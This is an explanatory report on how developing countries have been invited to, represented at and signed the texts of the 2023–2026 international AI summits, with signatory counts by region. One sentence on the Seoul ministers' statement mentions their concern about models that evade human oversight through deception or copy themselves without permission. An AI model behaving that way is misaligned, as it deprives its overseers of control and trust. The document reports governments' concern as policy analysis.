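# Developing countries and their priorities in the international AI summits, 2023–2026

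## The AI summits and the countries called developing

Since November 2023 governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They discuss how the technology may help their economies and what harm it may cause, and most of them endorse a joint declaration. Developing countries, roughly the low- and middle-income states of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, have taken part every time, though only a handful came to Bletchley Park. India, a developing country, hosted the fourth summit in February 2026.

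Developing countries have a large interest in AI but little influence in the industry. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) trace this imbalance to a concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few Western countries, with China as the main exception. Other countries end up adopting systems that companies designed for use elsewhere.

### The four summits

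The United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to seek agreement on the dangers of the most advanced AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed to identify shared safety risks and build policies to address them, while accepting that national approaches may differ. The summit also resulted in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

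South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers in person on the second, China Daily reported. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which names safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. A larger group of ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

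France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the objectives as wide access to independent and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

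India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. The organisers arranged the programme under seven headings, called chakras, including "democratizing AI resources", skills, science and energy efficiency. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) begins with the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits.

### A series without a charter

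The AI summits are not based on a treaty and have no secretariat or list of members. Any continuity comes from one host handing over to the next. The governments at Bletchley Park wrote only that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. In Seoul, the leaders named France as the next host. The Paris statement ends with a list of coming events that includes a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not India's summit, which the French presidency announced separately.

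Switzerland's route to the fifth summit shows how a government becomes host. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, told the Paris meeting that his country was interested in hosting. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, said it hoped to help shape the debate on how to use and govern AI and to strengthen Switzerland's reputation as a centre of research. According to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), by January 2026 it had secured the funding, largely from its existing budget, and had worked closely with India on the preparations. The final decision was to come in New Delhi. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced there that Geneva was ready and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027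 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

A government becomes host of an AI summit by volunteering, paying for it and agreeing terms with the previous host. No rule rotates the role among regions. The host sends the invitations, chooses the themes and leads the drafting, which is why the summit's official name has changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" within three years. A poor country therefore has no right to a seat and no body to appeal to if it is not invited, and it can host only if it can pay for a large international conference. At the United Nations, by contrast, every member state has a seat. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, drew people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

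The declarations create no legal duties. The drafters in New Delhi made this explicit by putting the words "voluntary" or "non-binding" beside nearly every framework they mentioned. The declarations are still useful evidence of what a large group of governments with very different interests were willing to endorse in a given month.

### Who counts as a developing country

"Developing country" has no agreed definition. The World Trade Organization lets each member decide whether it is one, while the World Bank sorts economies by income per person. Governments used the phrase in the Bletchley Park declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the Paris statement without saying which countries they meant. The New Delhi declaration, from the only one of the four summits with a developing country as sole host, refers to "all countries" instead and does not use the phrase.

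"Global South" is a looser, political name for much the same states, as opposed to the industrialised "North". The names do not match geography, since Australia counts as part of the North and India, which lies north of the equator, as part of the South. "Global South" is common in speeches and commentary but appears in none of the summit declarations.

Okolo and Raji prefer the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced "socioeconomic marginalization" and whose people others have racialised as ethnic minorities. This definition depends more on history and treatment than on present income, so a country can grow rich and remain in the group. Below, "developing countries" and "Global South" both mean the low- and middle-income states of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, though borderline cases are hard to classify.

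China is the hardest country to classify. It calls itself a developing country, but it also has some of the world's leading AI companies. Two works sympathetic to the South's complaints disagree about where it belongs. Okolo and Raji place it within the Global Majority. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, published by Research ICT Africa, a policy institute that argues for African interests, names China alongside the United Kingdom and the United States when it describes the Bletchley signatories as dominated by the Global North.

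Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are hard to classify for a different reason. All three are richer per person than some members of the European Union, but they lie in regions that most people count as Southern, and Okolo and Raji include Saudi Arabia in their group. The Emirates are due to host the 2028 summit, and if they count as part of the Global South, two of the first six summits will have had a Southern host, rather than just the one in India.

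Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are hard to classify. They belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that wrote one of the earliest sets of international AI principles, but Okolo and Raji include all four in the Global Majority. An analyst who used OECD membership as the dividing line would exclude them. South Korea, another OECD member, is easier to classify because Research ICT Africa, like Okolo and Raji, treats it as part of the North.

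Because the early summits were small, slight changes in the definition of a developing country produce large changes in the totals. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, seven are developing countries on almost any definition: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, India, Indonesia and the Philippines. Including Chile, China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates raises the count to twelve, and the share from a quarter to more than two-fifths. Türkiye, a middle-income OECD member on the edge of Europe and Asia, would add one more. At Seoul, the number of developing countries that adopted the leaders' declaration is one if Singapore is counted as developing and zero if it is not.

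Sources often publish figures without defining which countries count as developing. A Research ICT Africa article puts 75% of the New Delhi signatories in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, a total of 110%. Without a list of the countries in each group, readers cannot tell which figure is wrong. The article also gives the number of signatory nations as 88, but IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) shows that this total included international organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's list of signatories includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

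The counts below are therefore grouped by region (Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia, Southeast Asia, the Pacific), with hard cases named whenever they affect the result. Country totals exclude international organisations. This method gives no single percentage for "the Global South", since any such figure would depend mostly on whether China and the Gulf states were included.

### Frontier AI, compute, capacity building and safety institutes

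Much of the argument about the summits concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments described these as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. The models that qualify as frontier AI change as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when the delegates met but is far behind it three years later.

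Governments at Bletchley Park worried particularly about deliberate misuse and loss of control, and saw the greatest danger in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The ministers in Seoul wrote more specifically of models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They also recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". The United States had frontier developers to evaluate, but Kenya and the Philippines, which endorsed the same sentence, had none.

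Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Developers need a great deal of it to train a model, and more to run the model for millions of users. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model would reach a billion dollars by 2027, and report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Many developing countries lack even widespread internet access. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have access, according to figures Okolo and Raji cite.

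Capacity building, a term from development aid, covers training, funding and institutional support that let a country develop, use or regulate AI for itself. It would include a course for the staff of a data protection authority or a grant for a university laboratory, but not the sale of a finished chatbot to a ministry. At Bletchley Park, governments gave the subject part of one sentence, welcoming policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". The Seoul ministers spoke of joint research and talent development with developing countries. In Paris, the signatories stressed an urgent need to help developing countries build this capacity. None of these passages includes a sum of money or a date.

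An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first, to build the public sector's own ability to run safety tests and research. In a statement of intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration, leaders described the work of such institutes as research, testing and guidance, and set out to link them in an international network. They did not list licensing or banning models as part of that work. The institutes can still shape what counts as a safe model, since their tests define what developers look for. The ministers in Seoul acknowledged that testing methods need to take account of the world's different cultures and languages.

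### Three ways of being represented

When a government or commentator says that developing countries were represented at a summit, they may mean that those countries were invited, attended, or signed. This kind of representation is the easiest to check, because hosts publish lists. It is also the weakest, since a minister can arrive on the last day and endorse a text that officials elsewhere finished weeks before.

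Saying that a state influenced a summit's text is a stronger claim than saying it attended, and harder to establish. Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in originating an agreement, not an invitation to the sidelines or a signature on a finished document. A clause on capacity building may be there because African delegates fought for it, or because a European drafter saw no downside to including it. Records of who chaired the meeting and who submitted proposals are better evidence of influence than the wording alone.

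The remaining sense is a share in what the summit produces: money, training, computing power, and seats on the expert panels and in the networks that continue between meetings. A state can attend without getting this share. In Seoul, ministers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the ministerial statement, but the leaders' session the day before had produced the plan for a network of safety institutes, and no African, Latin American or South Asian government signed it. La Télé reported that Switzerland intends to press for everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries, when it hosts the summit in 2027. That could mean inviting more countries, showing them the draft earlier, or providing money.

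## How countries are invited and how summit texts are drafted

Before a government appears on a summit's list of signatories, the host invites it, preparatory groups work on the themes, diplomats settle a draft, and the host asks the government to endorse it. A country that first sees the text at the last stage can only accept or reject it, so joining early matters a great deal.

### The guest list

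The British government drew up a short guest list for the Bletchley Park summit. The final list, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 universities, charities and research bodies. Three of the governments were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one, Brazil, was Latin American. Chile endorsed the declaration a day later despite not being on the list. New Zealand, which had been listed, endorsed it only in October 2024, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from an Indian defence think tank.

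The rest of the list was weighted even more towards rich countries. Of the 46 research and civil society guests, only the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina came from Africa or Latin America. The multilateral guests included the European Commission and the Council of Europe, but no regional organisation from the Global South.

Only some of the governments invited to Bletchley Park took part in the leaders' talks. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, that all the invited governments met at ministerial level on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on safety testing. The same two groups met again in Seoul six months later, so a country outside the leaders' group at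 Bletchley was still outside it when the leaders planned the network of safety institutes.

France invited far more countries. Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 in Paris, and MP-IDSA reports that representatives of more than 100 came. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) write in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that India was the first host to drop the invitation-only rule. They report 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park. The general public could attend in New Delhi, so that figure reflects public access and does not show how many people took part in the negotiations.

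Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the organisers kept civil society out on the day that heads of state and technology executives gathered to hear Modi speak. They write of civil society's place at the summit that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted". Governments are better placed than charities, but they also attend on the host's terms.

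### The preparatory groups

Countries have their best chance to add something to a summit text in the preparatory groups, before the wording is settled. For the Paris summit, France set up a steering committee of about 30 countries and institutions, along with thematic working groups. Hickok and colleagues judged that these groups had a "variable impact".

India organised its preparations around seven working groups, one for each chakra. It chaired all of them and appointed co-chairs from other countries, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* explains. MP-IDSA gives the full line-up:

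| Working group | Indian chair | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Philippines, Rwanda |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Secretary, disability department | Nigeria, Switzerland |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Head of data science and AI, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Secretary, Ministry of Power | France |
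| Science | Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore |
| Democratising AI Resources | Secretary, statistics ministry | Egypt, Kenya |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog (a government think tank) | Indonesia, Netherlands |

Seven of the thirteen co-chairs were low- or middle-income countries, and four of those were African. Brazil was the only co-chair from Latin America. None of India's South Asian neighbours or the Pacific island states was a co-chair. Developing countries held both co-chair posts in the groups on skills and on access to AI resources, the subjects on which they ask for the most. The co-chairs of the science and efficiency groups were all rich countries, if Singapore is counted as one.

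India invited more countries to New Delhi, but few new ones gained the most influential positions. Six of the seven developing countries that held co-chair posts in 2026 had attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Egypt was the only newcomer. Nine low- or middle-income countries besides India attended in 2023, and all except China, Türkiye and Ukraine became co-chairs in 2026. An early invitation may lead to later ones because officials who know the process are easy to call on. Or India may simply have looked for large or digitally active governments, as Britain had.

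Other governments could join the groups as ordinary members. PIB, the Indian government's press office, said more than 100 countries "engaged" through them, which could mean anything from submitting a proposal to listening to one call. Three in-person meetings took place in India within nine days in January 2026. The official notices describe the groups as a place to identify challenges and share good practice (NeGD, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Mumbai*, 8 January; Digital India, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*, 10 January; Digital India, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad*, 16 January). A government that wanted to attend both these meetings and the summit in person had to pay for two trips to India in about six weeks, or keep an official there.

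Some of the preparation took place at accredited events in South Africa and Nairobi, which were easier for African officials to reach. On 28 January the French development agency, AFD, held a half-day meeting at its Paris headquarters and online to help prepare the Economic Growth and Social Good group. In the programme, *Building Bridges through AI*, AFD promised to highlight "specific needs and solutions from Africa and India". The programme listed several African entrepreneurs and the head of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, but only one official from an African ministry, a director from Senegal. Much of the morning went to start-up pitches and panels. Such an event can inform a working group about African needs, but it is a poor substitute for a government having its own seat in the group.

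Before the summit, MP-IDSA wrote that the groups' deliberations would feed into the leaders' declaration, and it listed casebooks of AI uses in fields such as health and education among the related products. The declaration did include voluntary frameworks, several of them in the groups' fields. Hickok and colleagues say that the IndiaAI website carries the groups' outcomes. They also conclude that the summit's broader participation did little to connect academic and civil society discussions with the decisions. The co-chairs' influence is harder to judge, because a published outcome does not show who proposed what. Kenya and Egypt had an opportunity to shape the work on access to AI resources, but establishing how far they used it would require the drafts or the recollections of the people involved.

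### The draft and the request to endorse

The summits have no charter, so no rule sets when the host must circulate a draft, who must receive it, or how long governments have to reply. Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of government, negotiate the text. Velasco and colleagues distinguish between observing, contributing to discussions and negotiating the final agreement, but the published lists of signatories don't show which of these each country did.

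The timing at Bletchley Park suggests that a summit's own sessions can do little to change its declaration. The British government published the declaration on the first of the two days. The text was already complete when ministers met, so any influence on it came in the weeks before.

Late drafts are a particular problem for small administrations. An official who receives one a few days before the summit may be the only person in government who works on AI, and may need approval from the foreign ministry, the technology ministry and the president's office. A larger ministry can have a lawyer and a technical adviser review the text the same afternoon. At the United Nations, a delegation can propose an amendment and ask for a vote on it, but the summits have no procedure for this.

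When the host asks for endorsements, countries must accept the whole text or stay off the list, though they can join late, as New Zealand did. A refusal matters only if others badly want the country's signature. The United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris because, according to MP-IDSA, it objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. The absence of Britain and the United States from the signatories became one of the main stories of that summit. Bhutan, Gambia and Suriname are all on the list of countries that India's Ministry of External Affairs published for the New Delhi declaration, but few people outside the negotiations would have noticed if any of them had refused.

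### Practical barriers

India's summit fell on the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo relay a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, that these dates kept out people who should have been there. Egypt and Indonesia, both co-chairs, have Muslim majorities, and the Lunar New Year is a major holiday in much of East and Southeast Asia. Indonesia, Bangladesh, Morocco and China still endorsed the declaration, according to the Indian ministry's list. The dates probably mattered more for researchers and campaigners than for governments, because they had no embassy in New Delhi to represent them.

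The main worries about Geneva are cost and visas. Alanoca and Okolo call it one of the world's most expensive cities and want the organisers to support the participants who need it most. Hickok and colleagues expect that attendance from the Global South, especially by civil society and academics, might drop without a dedicated effort. Both concerns are forecasts, though reasonable ones. Government delegates usually get visas more easily than doctoral students from Lagos or Dhaka, so official representation may be affected less than attendance by other participants.

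Shortages of staff and expertise also limit governments' participation, though less visibly than refused visas. *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025) reports that participants at a December 2025 workshop in Geneva said governments with little compute or technical expertise struggle to take part meaningfully. The number of forums makes this worse. An AI official in a small ministry may have to follow the UN's new panel and dialogue, UNESCO, a regional strategy such as the African Union's, and the summits, each with its own structure and calendar. India's summit preparations alone involved seven groups. The workshop also found that ministries of health, agriculture and education are often absent from these discussions, although AI's most tangible effects are in their fields. If a country is mainly interested in AI for crop advice or diagnosis, the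 officials who know what to ask for may therefore never see the draft summit text.

Hosts could ease some of these burdens by planning further ahead. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, and there is no multi-year agenda. Hickok and colleagues complain that this forces civil society to react to each summit as it comes. Finance ministries that set travel budgets a year in advance face a similar problem.

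### Proposals for a standing rule

Velasco and colleagues set out four ways of choosing participants. First, the host could keep deciding, perhaps together with the previous and next hosts. Second, the summit could have a fixed membership of countries that meet agreed criteria. Third, a permanent core could meet with guests the host chooses. Fourth, the summit could be open to every state. They recommend combining the second and third options in two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI. Track 2 would deal with uses of AI in the public interest and include a much wider group of countries.

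The suggested criteria for Track 1 include national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over frontier AI companies, concentration of expert talent, and existing or developing regulation. The memo lists the likely members as Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are the only low- or middle-income countries among them. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, all of which attended the main ministerial session at Bletchley Park, would move to Track 2. Leading AI companies would take part in Track 1, possibly as observers.

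Track 1 members would also choose the summit hosts, and only they could bid to host. They would set the Track 1 agenda and help decide whom to invite to Track 2, and any political declaration would focus on Track 1. The proposal includes rotation among regions and gives Africa as an example, but the memo's own list has no Track 1 member from Africa or Latin America, so neither region would have an eligible host when its turn came. Countries could join later because the group would periodically review its criteria, but the existing members would conduct that review.

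The case for a small group is that it can decide quickly and would include the governments with power over frontier developers. Kenya, for example, cannot order an American company to test a model. Velasco and colleagues add that states with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that handle broader AI questions, and that a summit open to everyone risks repeating the slow bargaining of those bodies. They point to Seoul, where companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises on managing severe risks.

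They also acknowledge the main objection, that such a group looks like "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". The problem is not only one of appearance, because people in countries with no frontier developer use the same models and are exposed to the same failures and misuse, often with fewer means of responding. Hickok and colleagues note that more than 80% of the world's population lives in the Global Majority, and argue that those most affected should help write the rules. The memo's contributors come from institutions in Europe, North America and China, with none in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. This may be one reason the criteria favour capable countries and leave out exposure to harm.

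The summits held so far provide some evidence for each side. Britain got 28 quite different countries to agree on the first day of a summit, and India later got about 90 signatures, including those of the United States and China, so large numbers do not seem to prevent a declaration. The two refusals in Paris had more to do with the content of the text than with how many countries attended. However, the New Delhi text is voluntary and, as Hickok and colleagues point out, has no mechanism for tracking what signatories do, which fits the memo's warning that wide participation dilutes results. A small group therefore makes most sense for narrow technical work with the companies and the governments that oversee them. Giving that group control over hosting and the declarations as well is much harder to justify.

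Hickok and colleagues would rather change how the broad summit works, with a transparent way of choosing hosts, a multi-year agenda, and sessions where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of on separate tracks. They focus mainly on civil society, but a predictable process would also help small governments.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland has promised an inclusive summit in 2027. In the months before it, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications plans to hold a series of events and consultations called Road to Geneva, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists governments, international organisations, academia, business and civil society as participants.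 Neither announcement specifies which states Switzerland will invite, and the office's page contains no offer of help with travel costs.

The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the 2027 Geneva summit. It has barred sponsors from influencing the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This rule addresses a complaint about corporate influence in New Delhi, but does not by itself give developing countries a larger part in the drafting.

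Swiss officials said they chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). After talks with Modi, President Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit and backed equitable access to AI's benefits, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has said it will co-host in 2027, but Hickok and colleagues described this as unconfirmed in April 2026.

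More specific ideas came from a consultation for the Swiss government in the spring. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) records a call to design inclusivity "as a process", through multilingual working groups with international participation and preparatory events in different regions. Contributors also brought up access for smaller states and developing countries. Road to Geneva partly meets these requests, since anyone can propose an event through the summit's website. How much this helps a small ministry will depend on whether some of the events are close enough for its officials to attend, and whether the Swiss drafters use what they hear there.

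## Which developing countries attended and signed, 2023–2026

Nine states from Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and 36 from the same regions have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The counts in the table below come from the lists in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the Australian Department of Industry's copy of both Seoul texts, the Paris list from the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

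| Text | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | South Asia | Southeast Asia | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 2: Brazil, Chile | 1: India | 3: Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 28, plus the EU |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1: Singapore | 10, plus the EU |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 2: Chile, Mexico | 1: India | 3: Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 27, plus the EU |
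| Paris statement, February 2025 | 7: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | 4: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | 1: India | 4: Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | 13: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | 6: Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Maldives, Nepal, Sri Lanka | 5: Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore | 90, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |

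The columns group countries by geography, so they include Singapore and Chile, which many analysts would not call developing countries. They leave out China, the Gulf states, Central Asia and Fiji, the only Pacific island state on any of the lists. The Bletchley row covers only the original signatories, so it omits New Zealand, which joined almost a year later.

### Numbers and shares

The number of signatories from the four regions has grown much more than their share of the total. They made up 32% of the countries at Bletchley Park, 33% of those that signed the Seoul ministers' statement, 28% in Paris and 40% in New Delhi. In Paris their number rose from nine to sixteen, but their share fell.

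The share fell because the whole European Union signed. Only six EU members had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but all 27 endorsed the Paris statement and made up almost half of its signatories. All 27 signed again in New Delhi. Without the EU members, the four regions' share rises from 41% at Bletchley Park and Seoul to 52% in Paris and 57% in New Delhi. Both calculations are correct, and whether they show stagnation or progress depends on whether EU members are counted.

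EU members approved the Paris statement through their routine written procedure for such texts. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), voting began on 5 February 2025 and ended the next evening, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour. EU governments therefore had a text to approve several days before the summit opened on 10 February. The African Union also took part in Paris, but only its Commission signed, and seven African states signed for themselves. The first English list of signatories included the European Commission "(and the 27 member states)" but listed the "AU Commission" alone.

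Africa's share of signatories rose only slightly, from 11% at Bletchley Park to 12% in Paris and 13% in New Delhi, although the number of African signatories quadrupled. Latin America and the Caribbean's share doubled to 14%, with nearly all of the increase coming in New Delhi. Southeast Asia's share fell from 11% to 6% because the region added only two signatories while the total more than tripled.

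The share of states that signed at New Delhi varied widely by region. Six of South Asia's eight states signed, all except Afghanistan and Pakistan, as did 13 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean and five of 11 in Southeast Asia. In Africa, the region with the most states, only 12 of 54 signed, even though New Delhi was the largest of the four summits. Most African governments have never endorsed any of the five texts.

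### The two lists from Seoul

Seoul is the only one of the four summits that produced two declarations with different signatories. Leaders of ten countries agreed the first: the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Ministers from those ten countries and 17 others agreed the second, and eight of the 17 were from the four regions.

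Most of the leaders' group had also been at Bletchley Park, and its members described their planned network on safety science as one "among key partners". They also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in later conversations about governing AI, but most of those stakeholders had no chance to sign the text containing this promise.

Some rich countries, including the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Israel and New Zealand, also appear only on the ministers' list. The division still affected developing countries more, because the leaders' group left out every low- and middle-income state in the series but only some of the rich ones.

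The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' statement as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model's abilities become too dangerous without safeguards. Nigeria and the Philippines were therefore part of the plan to work on thresholds.

The "27 nations" in the British release is the number of signatories to the ministers' statement, not the Seoul Declaration. Using that figure for the Declaration would be wrong and would hide the absence of African, Latin American and South Asian leaders.

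### Who signed every time

Kenya, Rwanda, Chile, India, Indonesia and Singapore are the only states from the four regions on all four of the Bletchley, Seoul ministers', Paris and New Delhi lists. Worldwide, 18 countries are on all four, or 19 if New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration counts. Singapore is the only state from the four regions that also signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, so it has endorsed all five texts.

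Four more states are missing from only one summit's list: Mexico from the Bletchley list, Brazil from the Seoul ministers' list, the Philippines from the Paris list and Nigeria from the New Delhi list. Cambodia, Morocco and Senegal signed in both Paris and New Delhi.

This record partly reflects which governments Britain invited in 2023. A state could sign all four times only if it had been at Bletchley Park, where only nine states from the four regions endorsed the declaration. Six of those nine signed every time. Morocco and Senegal have signed at both of the summits with long lists of signatories and may be as interested as Kenya, but Britain did not invite them.

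Most of the other signatories are new. Of the 41 states from the four regions that have endorsed at least one text, 28 have endorsed only one, and 24 of those 28 did so in New Delhi. Few developing countries therefore have a continuous record of signing. The Geneva summit in 2027 will show whether the newcomers sign again.

### Who dropped out

Seven of the 58 countries that signed in Paris are missing from the New Delhi list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. All but Monaco and the Vatican are from the four regions. Africa lost three signatories and gained eight, raising its total from seven to 12. Latin America lost Uruguay and gained ten. Southeast Asia lost Thailand, but the Philippines returned and Myanmar signed for the first time.

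Nigeria's absence from the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration is the most surprising. It had endorsed the main text at Bletchley Park, the ministers' statement in Seoul and the Paris statement, and it co-chaired India's working group on social empowerment. The other 12 co-chairs all signed. The list of signatories is the usual measure of support for the summit, but it omits Nigeria, which did more than most countries to prepare the event, and may include some that did little beyond replying to India's request.

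South Africa has signed only in Paris. Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was on neither Seoul list, and signed again in Paris. China did the same, although the British government confirmed that Chinese officials had taken part in Seoul.

A government may be missing from the list of signatories because it objected to the wording, sent nobody, or failed to get clearance in time. The absence of Thailand and Uruguay from the New Delhi list therefore does not show that they opposed the text.

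Several large developing countries have never signed any of the texts, including Argentina, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Ghana and Algeria, which are absent from all five lists. Their absence and the dropouts show that the New Delhi total is some way short of a common Global South position, even on a voluntary text.

### Why the New Delhi totals differ

Official and press accounts give the number of New Delhi signatories as 86, 88, 91 or 92. Late endorsements and the inclusion of organisations can explain all the differences.

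When the summit closed on 21 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported his words, but its headline counted the two organisations as countries and gave the figure as "88 Countries". The official release, quoted in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), gave the total as 88 countries and international organisations.

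Three days later the ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, as IANS reported. That made 89 countries and two organisations, or 91 in all. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, still gave this total in its issue for the second half of March. The Ministry of External Affairs' list has 92 entries, including 90 countries, so one more country must have joined after the 24 February announcement.

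| Count | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close of the summit, 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| After three late endorsements, 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Ministry of External Affairs' list | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The late endorsements matter more for developing countries than for the overall total, because all three countries the ministry named are in the four regions. Without them, Latin America and the Caribbean would have at most 11 signatories in New Delhi and South Asia at most five. The first list omitted Bangladesh, a country of more than 170 million people.

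Late signing became easier as the format of the texts changed. The Seoul texts open with the names of the governments that agreed to them ("We, the Ministers of Australia, Canada, Chile..."), so adding a country would mean rewriting the first sentence. The Paris and New Delhi texts list the names at the end. The host could add to that list at any time, so a government whose officials needed another week to get approval could still be included.

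### Two versions of the Paris list

The Paris total of 58 countries is correct, but one official copy names only 57. The Élysée, the office of the French president, issued this English text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February 2025. It has 58 numbered entries for countries, but it lists Estonia twice, as numbers 15 and 16, and omits Cambodia.

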